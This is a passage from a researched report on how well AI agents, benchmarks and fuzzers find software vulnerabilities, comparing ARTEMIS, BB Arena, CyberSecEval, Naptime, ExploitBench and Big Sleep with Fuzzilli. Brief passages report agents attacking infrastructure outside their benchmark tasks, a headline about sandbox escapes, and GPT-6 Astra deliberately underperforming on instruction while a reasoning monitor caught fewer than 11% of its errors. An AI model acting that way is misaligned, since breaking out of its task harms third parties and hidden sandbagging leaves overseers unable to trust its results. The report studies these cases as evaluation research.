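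ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once, and normally assigned another agent to a promising lead as soon as one appeared. By contrast, one professional noted a promising directory server but never returned to it, although other participants reported a flaw there.

To find out whether ARTEMIS was capable of finding the four missed flaws, the researchers ran the GPT-5 version again with five levels of hint. It had one attempt of up to two hours at each level:

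| Flaw | High hint | Medium hint | Low hint | General information | Name of the machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mail server | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Altered database query | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stored script | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Remote control without a password | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

The last row follows the paper's table, but the paper's text says that ARTEMIS found the remote control flaw with the medium and high hints. Either way, ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once and succeeded in eight of the 20 attempts. In the eight attempts without a specific hint, it found at most one flaw.

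Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS finds it harder to recognise a likely flaw than to carry out an attack. This fits the EVMbench results, where hints about a flaw greatly improved the agents' ability to exploit it. But ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each hint level, so chance could have affected the results a lot. It found the stored script with a low hint and missed it with a medium one, which is hard to explain except by ordinary variation between runs.

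ARTEMIS tended to miss the target in the attempts where it submitted more findings. With only general information about the database flaw, for example, it submitted six findings, and none was the right one. The researchers think it moved on after finding other problems on the same machine. In the attempts with the two vaguest kinds of hint, these other problems were all minor, simple or impossible to exploit.

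### Would reading the code have helped?

Every human participant in the ARTEMIS study was a penetration tester. The researchers didn't ask them to review the source code of the software on the network, so the results can't show whether ARTEMIS would find more or fewer flaws than a code reviewer.

Reading the source code might have exposed two of the four missed flaws. It could have shown that the program put a visitor's text directly into a database query and displayed a stored job title without removing scripts from it. Code can provide the same kind of clue as a hint.

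The open mail server and the remote control page seem to have resulted from how people set up the machines. The same is true of most of the nine valid findings from the mixed version of ARTEMIS, which included default passwords, file shares open to anyone, and outdated services. A reviewer could read all of the software's code without learning that somebody had left the factory password unchanged. Testing the running system is a better way to find flaws like these, and a code reviewer would need the configuration files as well as the code to compete.

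The professionals had ten hours, while penetration tests commonly last one or two weeks, so some of them may have had leads they had no time to follow. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, which made the network easier to attack. With only ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS, the ranking could easily have come out differently.

Jones and three other researchers on the paper are affiliated with Gray Swan, which sells automated red teaming and protection for AI agents. The company benefits if readers conclude that agents are already dangerous attackers. However, the paper reports the agent's false alarms and lists the flaws it missed, which makes the results easier to judge.

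The models in the study are now more than a year old, and the researchers expected progress in computer use to remove many of the problems with graphical interfaces. ARTEMIS's difficulties with the remote control page are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would do.

### Black-box scores in November 2026

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests agents on 100 small labs, which are vulnerable websites and APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data). The agents get no source code or hints. The labs are private, which reduces the risk that the models saw them in training, and every model uses the same scaffold.

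In the version from 25 November, Claude Opus 5 solved the most labs, 22 of 100. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each solved 21. These totals include a second attempt at labs that a model didn't solve the first time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 17 on the first attempt and four on the second.

The scores are low partly because the rules are strict. Each lab has four stages, from the first break to a complete attack, and an agent solves the lab only if it proves all four. For each stage, the benchmark's checker must record the action and the agent's log must contain the right proof. An agent that finds the flaw but can't complete the attack gets no credit in the main score, although finding the same flaw would normally complete a code reviewer's job.

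The number of rungs gives a rough idea of how often this happened. Claude Opus 5 proved 178 of the 400 rungs, 88 of them in the 22 labs it solved. The other 90 were in unsolved labs, which can contribute at most three rungs each, so they came from at least 30 labs. The model therefore proved at least one rung in at least 52 of the 100 labs, many more than the 22 it solved. But a rung isn't the same as a separate flaw, and proving an early one might mean only that the agent had found a way in.

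Some models may have scored poorly because they did less work. GPT-6 Sol solved only five labs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12. The newer model spent an average of six minutes on each lab, while most of the other models spent more than 20. It also used less than half as much text as its predecessor. It may have given up early, as Codex did on the university network.

The ranking also leaves out some of the strongest models. It has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Google model. BB Arena tested 31 configurations but ranked only 20, because safety refusals had stopped the other 11 in more than ten labs each. The score of 22, the best among the ranked models, may therefore understate what agents can do. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that on a different test, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat the hardest simulated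 network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

BB Arena's operator advertises similar labs as training material for AI developers. Low scores help sell that material by showing that models have room to improve. The labs are also private, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the tasks are fair or resemble ordinary websites.

The benchmark never gives agents the source code. A model might fail a lab because it can't see the code, or because the flaw would be hard to exploit even with the code. Running the same models on the same labs with the code, under the same time limits and scoring, would help separate these explanations.

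## What do capture-the-flag and CyberSecEval scores say about missed vulnerabilities?

Every lab in BB Arena contains a vulnerability for the agent to prove. Most of the security scores that AI developers publish come from tests like this, and in some tests the agent is given a description of the flaw. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how many flaws an agent would miss in an audit. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. In Dedaub's test that autumn, the same model found 40% to 60% of the serious flaws that auditors had reported in Solidity contracts.

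Low scores can be misleading too. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, raised the best score on one test from 0.05 to the maximum of 1.00 by giving the model tools and more attempts.

### How a capture-the-flag task differs from an audit

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a contestant must exploit a vulnerability to obtain a flag, a secret string that proves success. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on 40 such tasks from professional competitions.

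A capture-the-flag contestant knows that the target contains a flaw. If an agent has found nothing after an hour, it has missed something and should keep looking. An auditor who has found nothing can't draw that conclusion, because the code may contain twenty flaws or none.

The target is also usually small, while an auditor may face thousands of files. Glazunov and Brand, whose team searches widely used software for vulnerabilities, say that a large part of security research is finding the right places to look. In a complex system, researchers must also work out what an attacker could control. An isolated task requires little of this work.

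An agent in a capture-the-flag (CTF) task knows immediately that an attempt has worked because it gets the flag, but auditors have no such signal. CTF tasks usually don't penalize wrong guesses, so the score doesn't measure how many false alarms the agent would raise.

A contestant can also stop after the first success, which can hide a low recall. Suppose a program has ten flaws, any of which leads to the flag, and an agent has a 30% chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, then:

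P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − 0.3)^10 = 97%

The agent would solve 97% of such tasks with an average recall of only 30%. On the many CTF tasks that have a single intended flaw, its solve rate would equal its recall, but it would still have the advantage of knowing that there was a flaw to find.

Agents sometimes look for a way to the flag that bypasses the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how agents working on a benchmark called ExploitGym broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI then imitated the benchmark, using its hardest tasks, to test whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

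### What CyberSecEval measures

CyberSecEval is a set of security tests from Meta. Much of it measures how safely a model behaves, so a CyberSecEval score may be unrelated to how well the model finds vulnerabilities.

The first version, *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), tested seven models on writing secure code and refusing harmful requests. On average, they suggested vulnerable code in 30% of test cases and complied with 53% of requests to help with cyberattacks. A model could do well on both and still be unable to find a flaw in someone else's program.

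*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) added tests of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model processes. Between 26% and 41% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The paper also added tests of whether people could misuse a model's code interpreter, the tool it uses to run programs.

CyberSecEval 2 also tested whether models could exploit vulnerabilities in small programs, which is the part relevant to missed flaws. Bhatt and colleagues generated the programs artificially so models couldn't have memorised the answers. Models with coding ability did better, but none did well.

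*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) extended the earlier tests and applied them to Llama 3 and other models. It included a human uplift study, which measures how much better people perform with a model's help. It also found that safeguards could reduce several of the risks. These results concern the harm a model might do or enable, so they can't be used to estimate how many flaws it would miss as a reviewer.

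### Project Naptime's rerun

The exploitation tests in CyberSecEval 2 gave a model the source code of a C++ program and asked for an input. In the buffer overflow tests, the input had to make the program print a score that was impossible in normal use, and in the "advanced memory corruption" tests it had to crash the program. The model had to reply with the input alone, so it couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an input that almost worked.

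Glazunov and Brand considered this unrealistically difficult, because human researchers repeatedly form a hypothesis, test it and revise it. They reran the tests with Naptime, a system they had been developing since 2023. It let the model browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the target program in a debugger. The model could make up to 20 independent attempts of up to 16 steps each, and a program checked whether each attempt had worked.

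The best score rose from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the memory corruption tests. But Glazunov and Brand then noticed a much easier way to crash many of the memory corruption programs, which Meta hadn't intended. After they removed it, the best score was 0.58.

The table separates the effect of the tools from the effect of more attempts. It uses the corrected version of the memory corruption tests, in which both methods also had AddressSanitizer, a tool that makes memory errors easier to detect.

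| Test and model | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
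| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On the buffer overflow tests, tools raised the score far more than repeated attempts did. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 in a single attempt with Naptime, compared with 0.20 in 20 attempts without it. All the successes with Meta's prompt were partial solutions, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score from these to level off at around 0.50 however many times the model tried.

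The memory corruption results are less clear. With a single attempt, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only slightly and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The large gains appeared when the models could make several attempts. Several attempts help only if an automatic check can pick out the one that worked, and an agent looking for logic bugs usually has no such check.

Glazunov and Brand also raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's best buffer overflow score from 0.26 to 0.72 by adding one sentence to Naptime's prompt. The sentence told the model that it had to exploit a vulnerability, which Meta's prompt had left out. This made the goal clearer, but it also revealed that a vulnerability existed, which an auditor can't know in advance.

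The rerun shows that a low score can reflect the test method more than the model. Meta's paper had concluded from low average scores that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their present state. Glazunov and Brand warned that testers could overlook a breakthrough if the test methods kept models from using their full abilities.

They didn't claim that the high scores made models good security researchers, and thought models still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect the team's daily work. But by November 2024, a successor called Big Sleep had found a previously unreported memory flaw in SQLite (Willison, 2024), which the developers fixed before it reached a release. Big Sleep was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had scored 0.01 with Meta's prompt.

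All these models are long out of date, and the scores are useful now only as history.

### How much benchmarks reveal in advance

Later benchmarks use real vulnerabilities and give agents proper tools. They differ in how much they tell the agent, and most of them measure its ability to exploit a flaw more than its ability to find one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI progress, describes many of them. The table runs roughly from the least information to the most:

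| Benchmark | What the agent has at the start | What counts as success | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | A CTF task | Obtaining the flag | Essentially solved by Claude Mythos Preview |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI ran it | A web application with an exploitable flaw, but no description or source code | Any of eight kinds of attack, such as reading private files | Retired by OpenAI as too easy |
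| CyberGym | A description of a past flaw | A crash that the repaired version doesn't suffer | 85.6% (GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026) |
| ExploitBench | A description of a past flaw, the source code and the repair | Up to 16 steps towards running the attacker's own code | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ExploitGym | A description, the source code and an input that triggers the flaw | Running code on the target and reading a secret | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |

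NYU CTF Bench is another collection of CTF tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested whether a model could solve each task in a filtered subset of it within 12 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company has retired its internal CTF test because models had become too good at it.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is meant to be more realistic than abstracted CTF tasks and contains 40 web applications with known vulnerabilities. OpenAI used 34 of them and withheld the descriptions and the code, so the test was similar to a black-box penetration test. But the agent needed only one successful attack on each application, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean it could find every flaw.

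CyberGym is much larger, with 1,507 past vulnerabilities. An agent given a flaw's description can skip most of the search, but it still has to find the relevant code and work out which input reaches it, as an auditor does. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives the scores of three models from June 2026: 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. These scores may be close to the maximum, because Epoch AI judged about 5% of the descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym from its reports for the same reason OpenAI dropped its CTF test.

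ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent receives the code change that repaired each flaw, so it can see where the mistake was. The benchmark therefore tests how far an agent can get after somebody else has found the flaw, and measures almost nothing about its ability to find one.

ExploitGym gives the agent even more help, but its scores are the lowest in the table because running code on the target is so difficult. Scores on different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly. The agent already knows about every flaw in ExploitGym, so a score of 42% doesn't mean that it would miss 58% of the flaws in a program.

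### GPT-6 Astra's scores

Scores on ExploitBench rose quickly. *ExploitBench* (2026), a blog post about the benchmark, reports that in May 2026 Mythos Preview could use 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code, and GPT-5.5 could use two. In September, GPT-6 Astra could use all 41. OpenAI combined five attempts at each flaw, so one complete success earned full marks, but Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning setting.

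OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated this result, because all the flaws were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and exploited that one.

To reduce this problem, OpenAI built a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws, which became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%. The drop from 100% can't be attributed to contamination alone, because the new test counts only full success and requires attacks to work on official versions of Chrome. Some of the 20 flaws may not allow such an attack.

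The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous model on these and other tests. The scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, and from the system card:

| Test | What it involves | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploiting 41 known flaws | 78.5% | 100% |
| Newer ExploitBench set | Exploiting 20 recent known flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting 869 known flaws | 30.3% | 42.4% |
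| SEC-bench Pro | Finding and triggering 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| Sandbox Bench | Finding and exploiting flaws in 22 programs | 1 of 22 (5%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| FrontierCyber | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber are more relevant to missed vulnerabilities than ExploitBench is, because the agent has to find the flaws itself. All but one of the vulnerabilities in Sandbox Bench were previously unknown, so Astra couldn't have read about them. But an agent needs only one successful attack per challenge, and the score doesn't count other flaws the agent may have missed.

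GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on small security challenges would have been a poor predictor of its results on larger ones. The security company Irregular ran three sets of tests on the model. Astra succeeded every time on small, separate challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it succeeded in 59% of attempts on ten long scenarios that required a series of attacks, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the third set, FrontierCyber, Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

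OpenAI's own experts had more success against hardened software. They asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and gave it source code, tools and up to 64 copies of itself. It found several previously unknown flaws in each target and built working attacks. The attack on the browser's official version took 41 hours in total. Astra can find flaws that many people have missed, but the result doesn't show what share of the flaws in each target it found.

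These scores don't cover the newest models. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November model is better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor.

### Does a high score mean few missed flaws?

Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, which describes each flaw in advance. When it reviewed the code for Anthropic's 21 logic bugs, it found 20 if it knew which rule was broken and 11 if it didn't. An auditor's conditions are closer to the second case, whereas a test that describes the flaw is closer to the first.

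The two tests contain different kinds of flaw, so the match is only approximate. That difference is also a reason not to apply the benchmark scores to audits. CyberGym requires a crash, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym require the agent to take control of a program. An agent would earn no credit on any of these tests for finding a logic bug, such as a shop showing customers each other's invoices. Many of the flaws that agents missed in smart contract audits were logic bugs.

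CyberGym also illustrates how much easier it is to find any flaw than a particular one. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic found that leading models could crash the target more than 95% of the time if any crash counted. An agent that triggers a different crash may have found another real flaw, but it has still missed the listed one.

Mythos Preview achieved a perfect score on SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 Ethereum smart contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. It had eight attempts at each contract and needed only one working attack for each. By contrast, an audit report is expected to list all the serious flaws, and EVMbench's audits contain three on average. The attacks in SCONE-Bench were also old enough that accounts of some of them might have been in the model's training data.

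Epoch AI concluded in June 2026 that no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code was still difficult enough to separate the best models. The closest substitute it knew of was a private Anthropic test on programs from OSS-Fuzz. Mythos 5 triggered a crash in 80% of cases, Mythos Preview in 77% and Opus 4.8 in 62%. Because this test also relies on crashes, it also misses logic bugs.

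Without such a benchmark, Epoch AI looked at results from real software. In May 2026, soon after Anthropic gave some companies access to Mythos Preview, 21 organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

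In curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The earlier tools may have left few flaws to find, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that it missed many. A CTF task avoids this uncertainty because there is always something to find.

A high exploitation score is probably better evidence of precision than of recall. An agent that can build a working attack can test each flaw it flags and drop those it fails to exploit. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why users of Mythos Preview reported few false alarms. But this testing can't recover flaws that the agent never flagged.

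### Does a low score mean that an agent can't find flaws?

Naptime is the clearest case of a low score caused by the test, but newer benchmarks have similar problems. On OpenAI's set of 20 recent V8 flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns. At similar settings, it scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. That is still far below Astra's 39.0%, so these limits explain only part of the gap between the two models.

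A perfect score is sometimes impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws in an earlier, slightly larger version of the benchmark let an attacker run code, even with standard defences switched off. If the same range applies to the current version, Astra's score of 42.4% is about 60% to 70% of the highest possible score. OpenAI found that SEC-bench Pro's public grading program couldn't always trace a crash to the right cause, which limited the score any model could reach, so it had another agent check the results instead.

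An agent that is good at finding flaws can also score low on exploitation. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 built working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, Mythos 5 in 221 and Opus 5 in 131. But Opus 5 earned at least half marks in 87% of trials, close to Mythos 5's 90%, and Anthropic notes that the three models are much closer at identifying vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 5's weakness at building exploits may matter little to a company that wants an agent to review its code.

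Models may also refuse the task, as they often did in BB Arena's tests, or do badly on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also instructed it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. A low score alone therefore can't rule out deliberate underperformance, though these results don't show that Astra underperforms without being asked. OpenAI treats all its capability scores as lower bounds, since better instructions, longer runs or a different scaffold might raise them.

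Low scores are still some evidence that a model lacks the ability, especially if they stay low when the testers improve the conditions. GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved on the buffer overflow tests with Naptime's tools, scoring 0.21 in 20 attempts compared with 0.19 without them. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggled to combine the tools, though they expected a clearer prompt to help.

A miss is easier to interpret if testers first check that the model can recognise the flaw. swelljoe did this with nine real vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. Several models could identify each one when told exactly where to look and what to look for. The benchmark then gave models the old code without those hints. If a model recognises a flaw with the hints but misses it without them, the likely cause is a failure to locate it.

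## What does fuzzing find that language models miss, and the reverse?

Google uses a fuzzer and a language model agent to look for flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Between April and September 2026, the fuzzer reported 37 vulnerabilities that led to a fix, and the agent reported 45. Each tool missed most of the vulnerabilities the other reported, although experiments suggest their findings could have overlapped more.

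A fuzzer can find flaws without any guess about where they are, but it has difficulty triggering those that require a very specific input. A language model agent can sometimes work out that input by reading the code. Using both together can also find flaws that neither finds alone.

### How a fuzzer chooses its inputs

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means that they record which parts of the program each input reaches and use this to decide which inputs to keep. Moroz and Serebryany (2016), in *Guided in-process fuzzing of Chrome components*, describe one such fuzzer, libFuzzer. It changes inputs directly in memory and doesn't start a new process for each one, so it can try a great many. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs, called seeds, and repeats these steps:

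1. Pick a saved input and change it at random.
2. Run the program on the changed input.
3. If the program crashes, report the input.
4. If the input reached new code, save it for further changes. Otherwise, discard it.

*Advancements in JavaScript Engine Fuzzing* (Smith, 2023) gives the example of a program that reads two numbers and crashes only if the first is 42 and the second is 43. If each number can have 1,000 values, a fuzzer that guesses both blindly needs 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 attempts on average. A fuzzer that tracks which code each input runs detects that 42 leads to new code, saves that input, and then only has to vary the second number, so it needs about 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 attempts.

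Coverage can't distinguish a dangerous input from a harmless one if both run the same code. Ganguly and Menzies (2025), in *From Coverage to Causes*, point out that coverage-guided fuzzers often ignore inputs that would trigger a vulnerability because those inputs don't increase coverage.

The fuzzer also needs a test program, often called a harness, that passes each input to the code under test. The fuzzer can't find flaws in a function that the harness never calls. CERT Polska's *Autonomous fuzzing process under LLM supervision* (2026) says preparing a fuzzing run takes many hours, and describes a system in which a language model does this work.

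A function that already has a test program may benefit from another. Google (2024) reported a new vulnerability in cJSON, a library for reading JSON, after a model wrote a test program for a function already covered by a human-written one. Running every line of a function doesn't test every state it can be in, and different settings can expose different bugs.

Finally, the fuzzer needs an oracle, which is a way to detect that a bug has occurred. Many memory errors don't crash a program immediately, so testers often add AddressSanitizer to catch them. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) discusses building oracles for logic bugs in site isolation, the browser feature that keeps websites separate. Anthropic found that fuzzing for logic bugs remains difficult even with a model's help.

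### Why fuzzing missed the libwebp flaw

In 2023, attackers exploited a serious memory flaw in libwebp, Google's WebP image library, which both Chrome and Safari use. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been testing the library but missed the flaw.

In SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, the lead developer of the fuzzer AFL++ investigates why fuzzing had not found the flaw. Two of the library's seven existing test programs could reach the vulnerable code and crash when given a malicious image, and AddressSanitizer detected the crash. The fuzzer missed the flaw because it had never produced an image that triggered it.

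SRLabs then ran AFL++ on the old version of the library for three days and found nothing, even though the developer had limited coverage tracking to functions related to the crash to save time. The fuzzer succeeded only with a seed that already contained two thirds of the data needed to trigger the flaw, and even then it took about 40 hours. An earlier version of the article reported a success, but the developer had accidentally included a partly corrupted image among the seeds.

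The flaw occurs when tables described by the image take up slightly more memory than the library has reserved. If the tables are smaller, nothing goes wrong, and if they are larger, the library rejects the image. SRLabs estimates that the fuzzer would have had to guess about 20 bytes without any help from coverage. Each byte has 256 possible values, so if only one combination worked, the number of possibilities would be:

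256^20 ≈ 1.5 × 10^48

If coverage had confirmed each correct byte separately, as it does with the two numbers in Smith's example, the fuzzer would have needed only about 20 × 256 = 5,120 attempts. More computing power can't make up for a difference of this size.

Fuzzers have missed other famous flaws for different reasons. SRLabs attributes the failure to find Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, to the limits of the test programs. Shellshock, a flaw in a program that runs typed commands, was a type of vulnerability that fuzzers didn't check for. These failures correspond to the three chances described for black-box testing: fuzzers didn't reach Heartbleed, didn't trigger the libwebp flaw, and wouldn't have recognised Shellshock.

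SRLabs also criticises OSS-Fuzz for runs that last only a few hours and for merging results in a way that loses 10% to 20% of the coverage that AFL++ finds. Fixing these problems might reveal other flaws, but SRLabs doesn't think it would have revealed this one.

Somebody reading the code can compare the size of the largest possible tables with the memory the library reserves for them, without having to guess the 20 bytes. But libwebp's source code was public, and human reviewers had apparently missed the flaw too.

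### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on the same code

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on V8. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines. It generates JavaScript programs instead of changing random bytes, which makes it a much stronger competitor than a general-purpose fuzzer. Big Sleep is the language model system that grew out of Project Naptime.

Both tools mainly examine newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes, and writes a test case for each bug it finds. Both send their findings to ClusterFuzz, a Google system that sorts crashes and files bug reports. Groß counted reports from April to September 2026, because Big Sleep's automatic reviews only began in April.

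| What is counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classified as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep does better in the first row, but many of its early reports concerned configuration problems. In one case, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. These were real bugs with little effect on security.

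Fuzzilli leads by almost two to one in the second row, but that row includes duplicates and reports of intended behaviour. In one case, ClusterFuzz filed a Fuzzilli report on 11 May and closed it the same day without a response from any developer. Groß thinks it was probably a duplicate of another report whose crash looked slightly different. When developers fixed the other bug, the test case stopped working.

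Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if nobody had marked the report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and developers had made at least one fix that referred to it. This filter removed 79% of Fuzzilli's reported vulnerabilities and 53% of Big Sleep's. Groß calls the result roughly a tie.

The two tools overlapped by 25% in the specific vulnerabilities they reported. Groß warns that this comparison tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a flaw soon after one tool reports it, before the other finds it. Removing duplicate reports could also hide overlap if only the first tool to report a shared flaw gets credit for it.

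To correct for this, Groß separately tested whether both approaches could in theory find vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and found an overlap of roughly 60%. The 60% figure is probably the better guide to what the tools can do, while 25% is the overlap Google actually got from running them side by side. Even at 60%, many vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the approaches, and Groß recommends that software companies use both.

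The comparison doesn't show which tool is better value. Groß gives no cost per bug because Google hasn't tuned either system for cost and has put less work into making Big Sleep efficient. The comparison also covers only one program, which has had an unusually good fuzzer for years.

### Which flaws only one approach finds

Agents have an advantage when the same mistake appears in very different code. Park and Yun (*Agentic Fuzzing*, 2026) built AFuzz, a system in which agents study a past bug, look for places where its underlying cause might recur, and run code to test their suspicions. Despite its name, AFuzz relies mainly on the agents' reasoning rather than on code coverage.

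One of AFuzz's starting points was a V8 vulnerability that Big Sleep had found, in which one of V8's compilers stored a count in a field too small for it. AFuzz found the same mistake in another V8 compiler. A fuzzer starting from the first bug's test case would have been unlikely to find the second, because one bug is triggered by a JavaScript program and the other by a WebAssembly program. A search for similar code would probably have failed too, because the two compilers implement the count differently. Big Sleep had also missed the second bug.

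In about a month, AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, including three duplicates. Google paid a total of $35,000 for four of the bugs. Using V8's past bugs as a guide, AFuzz found 19 more bugs in the JavaScript engines of Firefox and Safari, including one duplicate. Park and Yun could afford to process only about 750 of the 3,146 past bugs they had collected, so AFuzz might have found more with a larger budget.

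Park and Yun describe several of these as logic bugs. V8's developers have observed that its vulnerabilities are rarely simple memory errors, and that most are logic bugs an attacker can exploit to corrupt memory. An agent can reason about that corruption even if the faulty code doesn't crash.

In a 2023 talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith noted that fuzzers also have trouble with concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. Programs that go through a series of states are also difficult for fuzzers. Marchand (2026), in *Snapshotting our way to CVE-2026-9539*, describes a fuzzer built to explore such programs and explains why it missed the flaw named in the title.

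But agents also find ordinary memory errors that fuzzers could have recognised. The 372 reports about radare2 that its maintainer, pancake, received came with crash logs from AddressSanitizer, which pancake had already been using with a fuzzer. The fuzzer probably missed these errors because it lacked suitable inputs. In 2024, after Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, Google's researchers failed to find the same flaw by fuzzing for 150 hours of processor time, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says Its AI Found SQLite Vulnerability That Fuzzing Missed*. This is weaker evidence because that is a short fuzzing run, and a longer one might have found the flaw.

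There is less evidence about which flaws fuzzers find and agents miss. Fuzzilli reported more than 20 actionable vulnerabilities that Big Sleep didn't, even if the 25% overlap is a share of the two tools' combined findings. V8 has an interpreter and several compilers, and can switch between them while a program is running. Agents may struggle to predict every interaction between these components, while a fuzzer can trigger one by chance. This would explain some of Fuzzilli's finds, but Big Sleep might have found others in a second run.

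### Estimating what both tools missed

The overlap between two tools' findings gives a rough estimate of how many flaws neither found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Suppose somebody catches some fish in a lake, marks them, puts them back, and later catches a second batch. The smaller the share of the second batch that has marks, the more fish the lake probably contains beyond those in the first catch.

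Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the sizes of the two catches, *m* the number of fish in both, and *N* the total in the lake. The share of marked fish should be about the same in the second catch as in the whole lake:

*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

With vulnerabilities instead of fish, *n*₁ is 37 and *n*₂ is 45. Groß's summary gives the overlap as a percentage and not as a number of vulnerabilities, and an overlap of 25% can mean different things. Most often it means the shared findings as a percentage of everything that either tool found. In that case, *m* / (37 + 45 − *m*) = 0.25, which makes *m* about 16. The table also shows the results if the 25% is a share of one tool's findings:

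| If the overlap is 25% of | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything either tool found | 16 | 66 | 102 | 36 |
| Big Sleep's 45 | 11 | 71 | 148 | 77 |
| Fuzzilli's 37 | 9 | 73 | 180 | 107 |

With the most common definition, the two tools together found about two thirds of the vulnerabilities and missed about 36. If the same findings had the 60% overlap seen in the experiments, the estimated number missed would fall to between 3 and 15, depending on the definition. These estimates depend too heavily on the overlap to be reliable counts.

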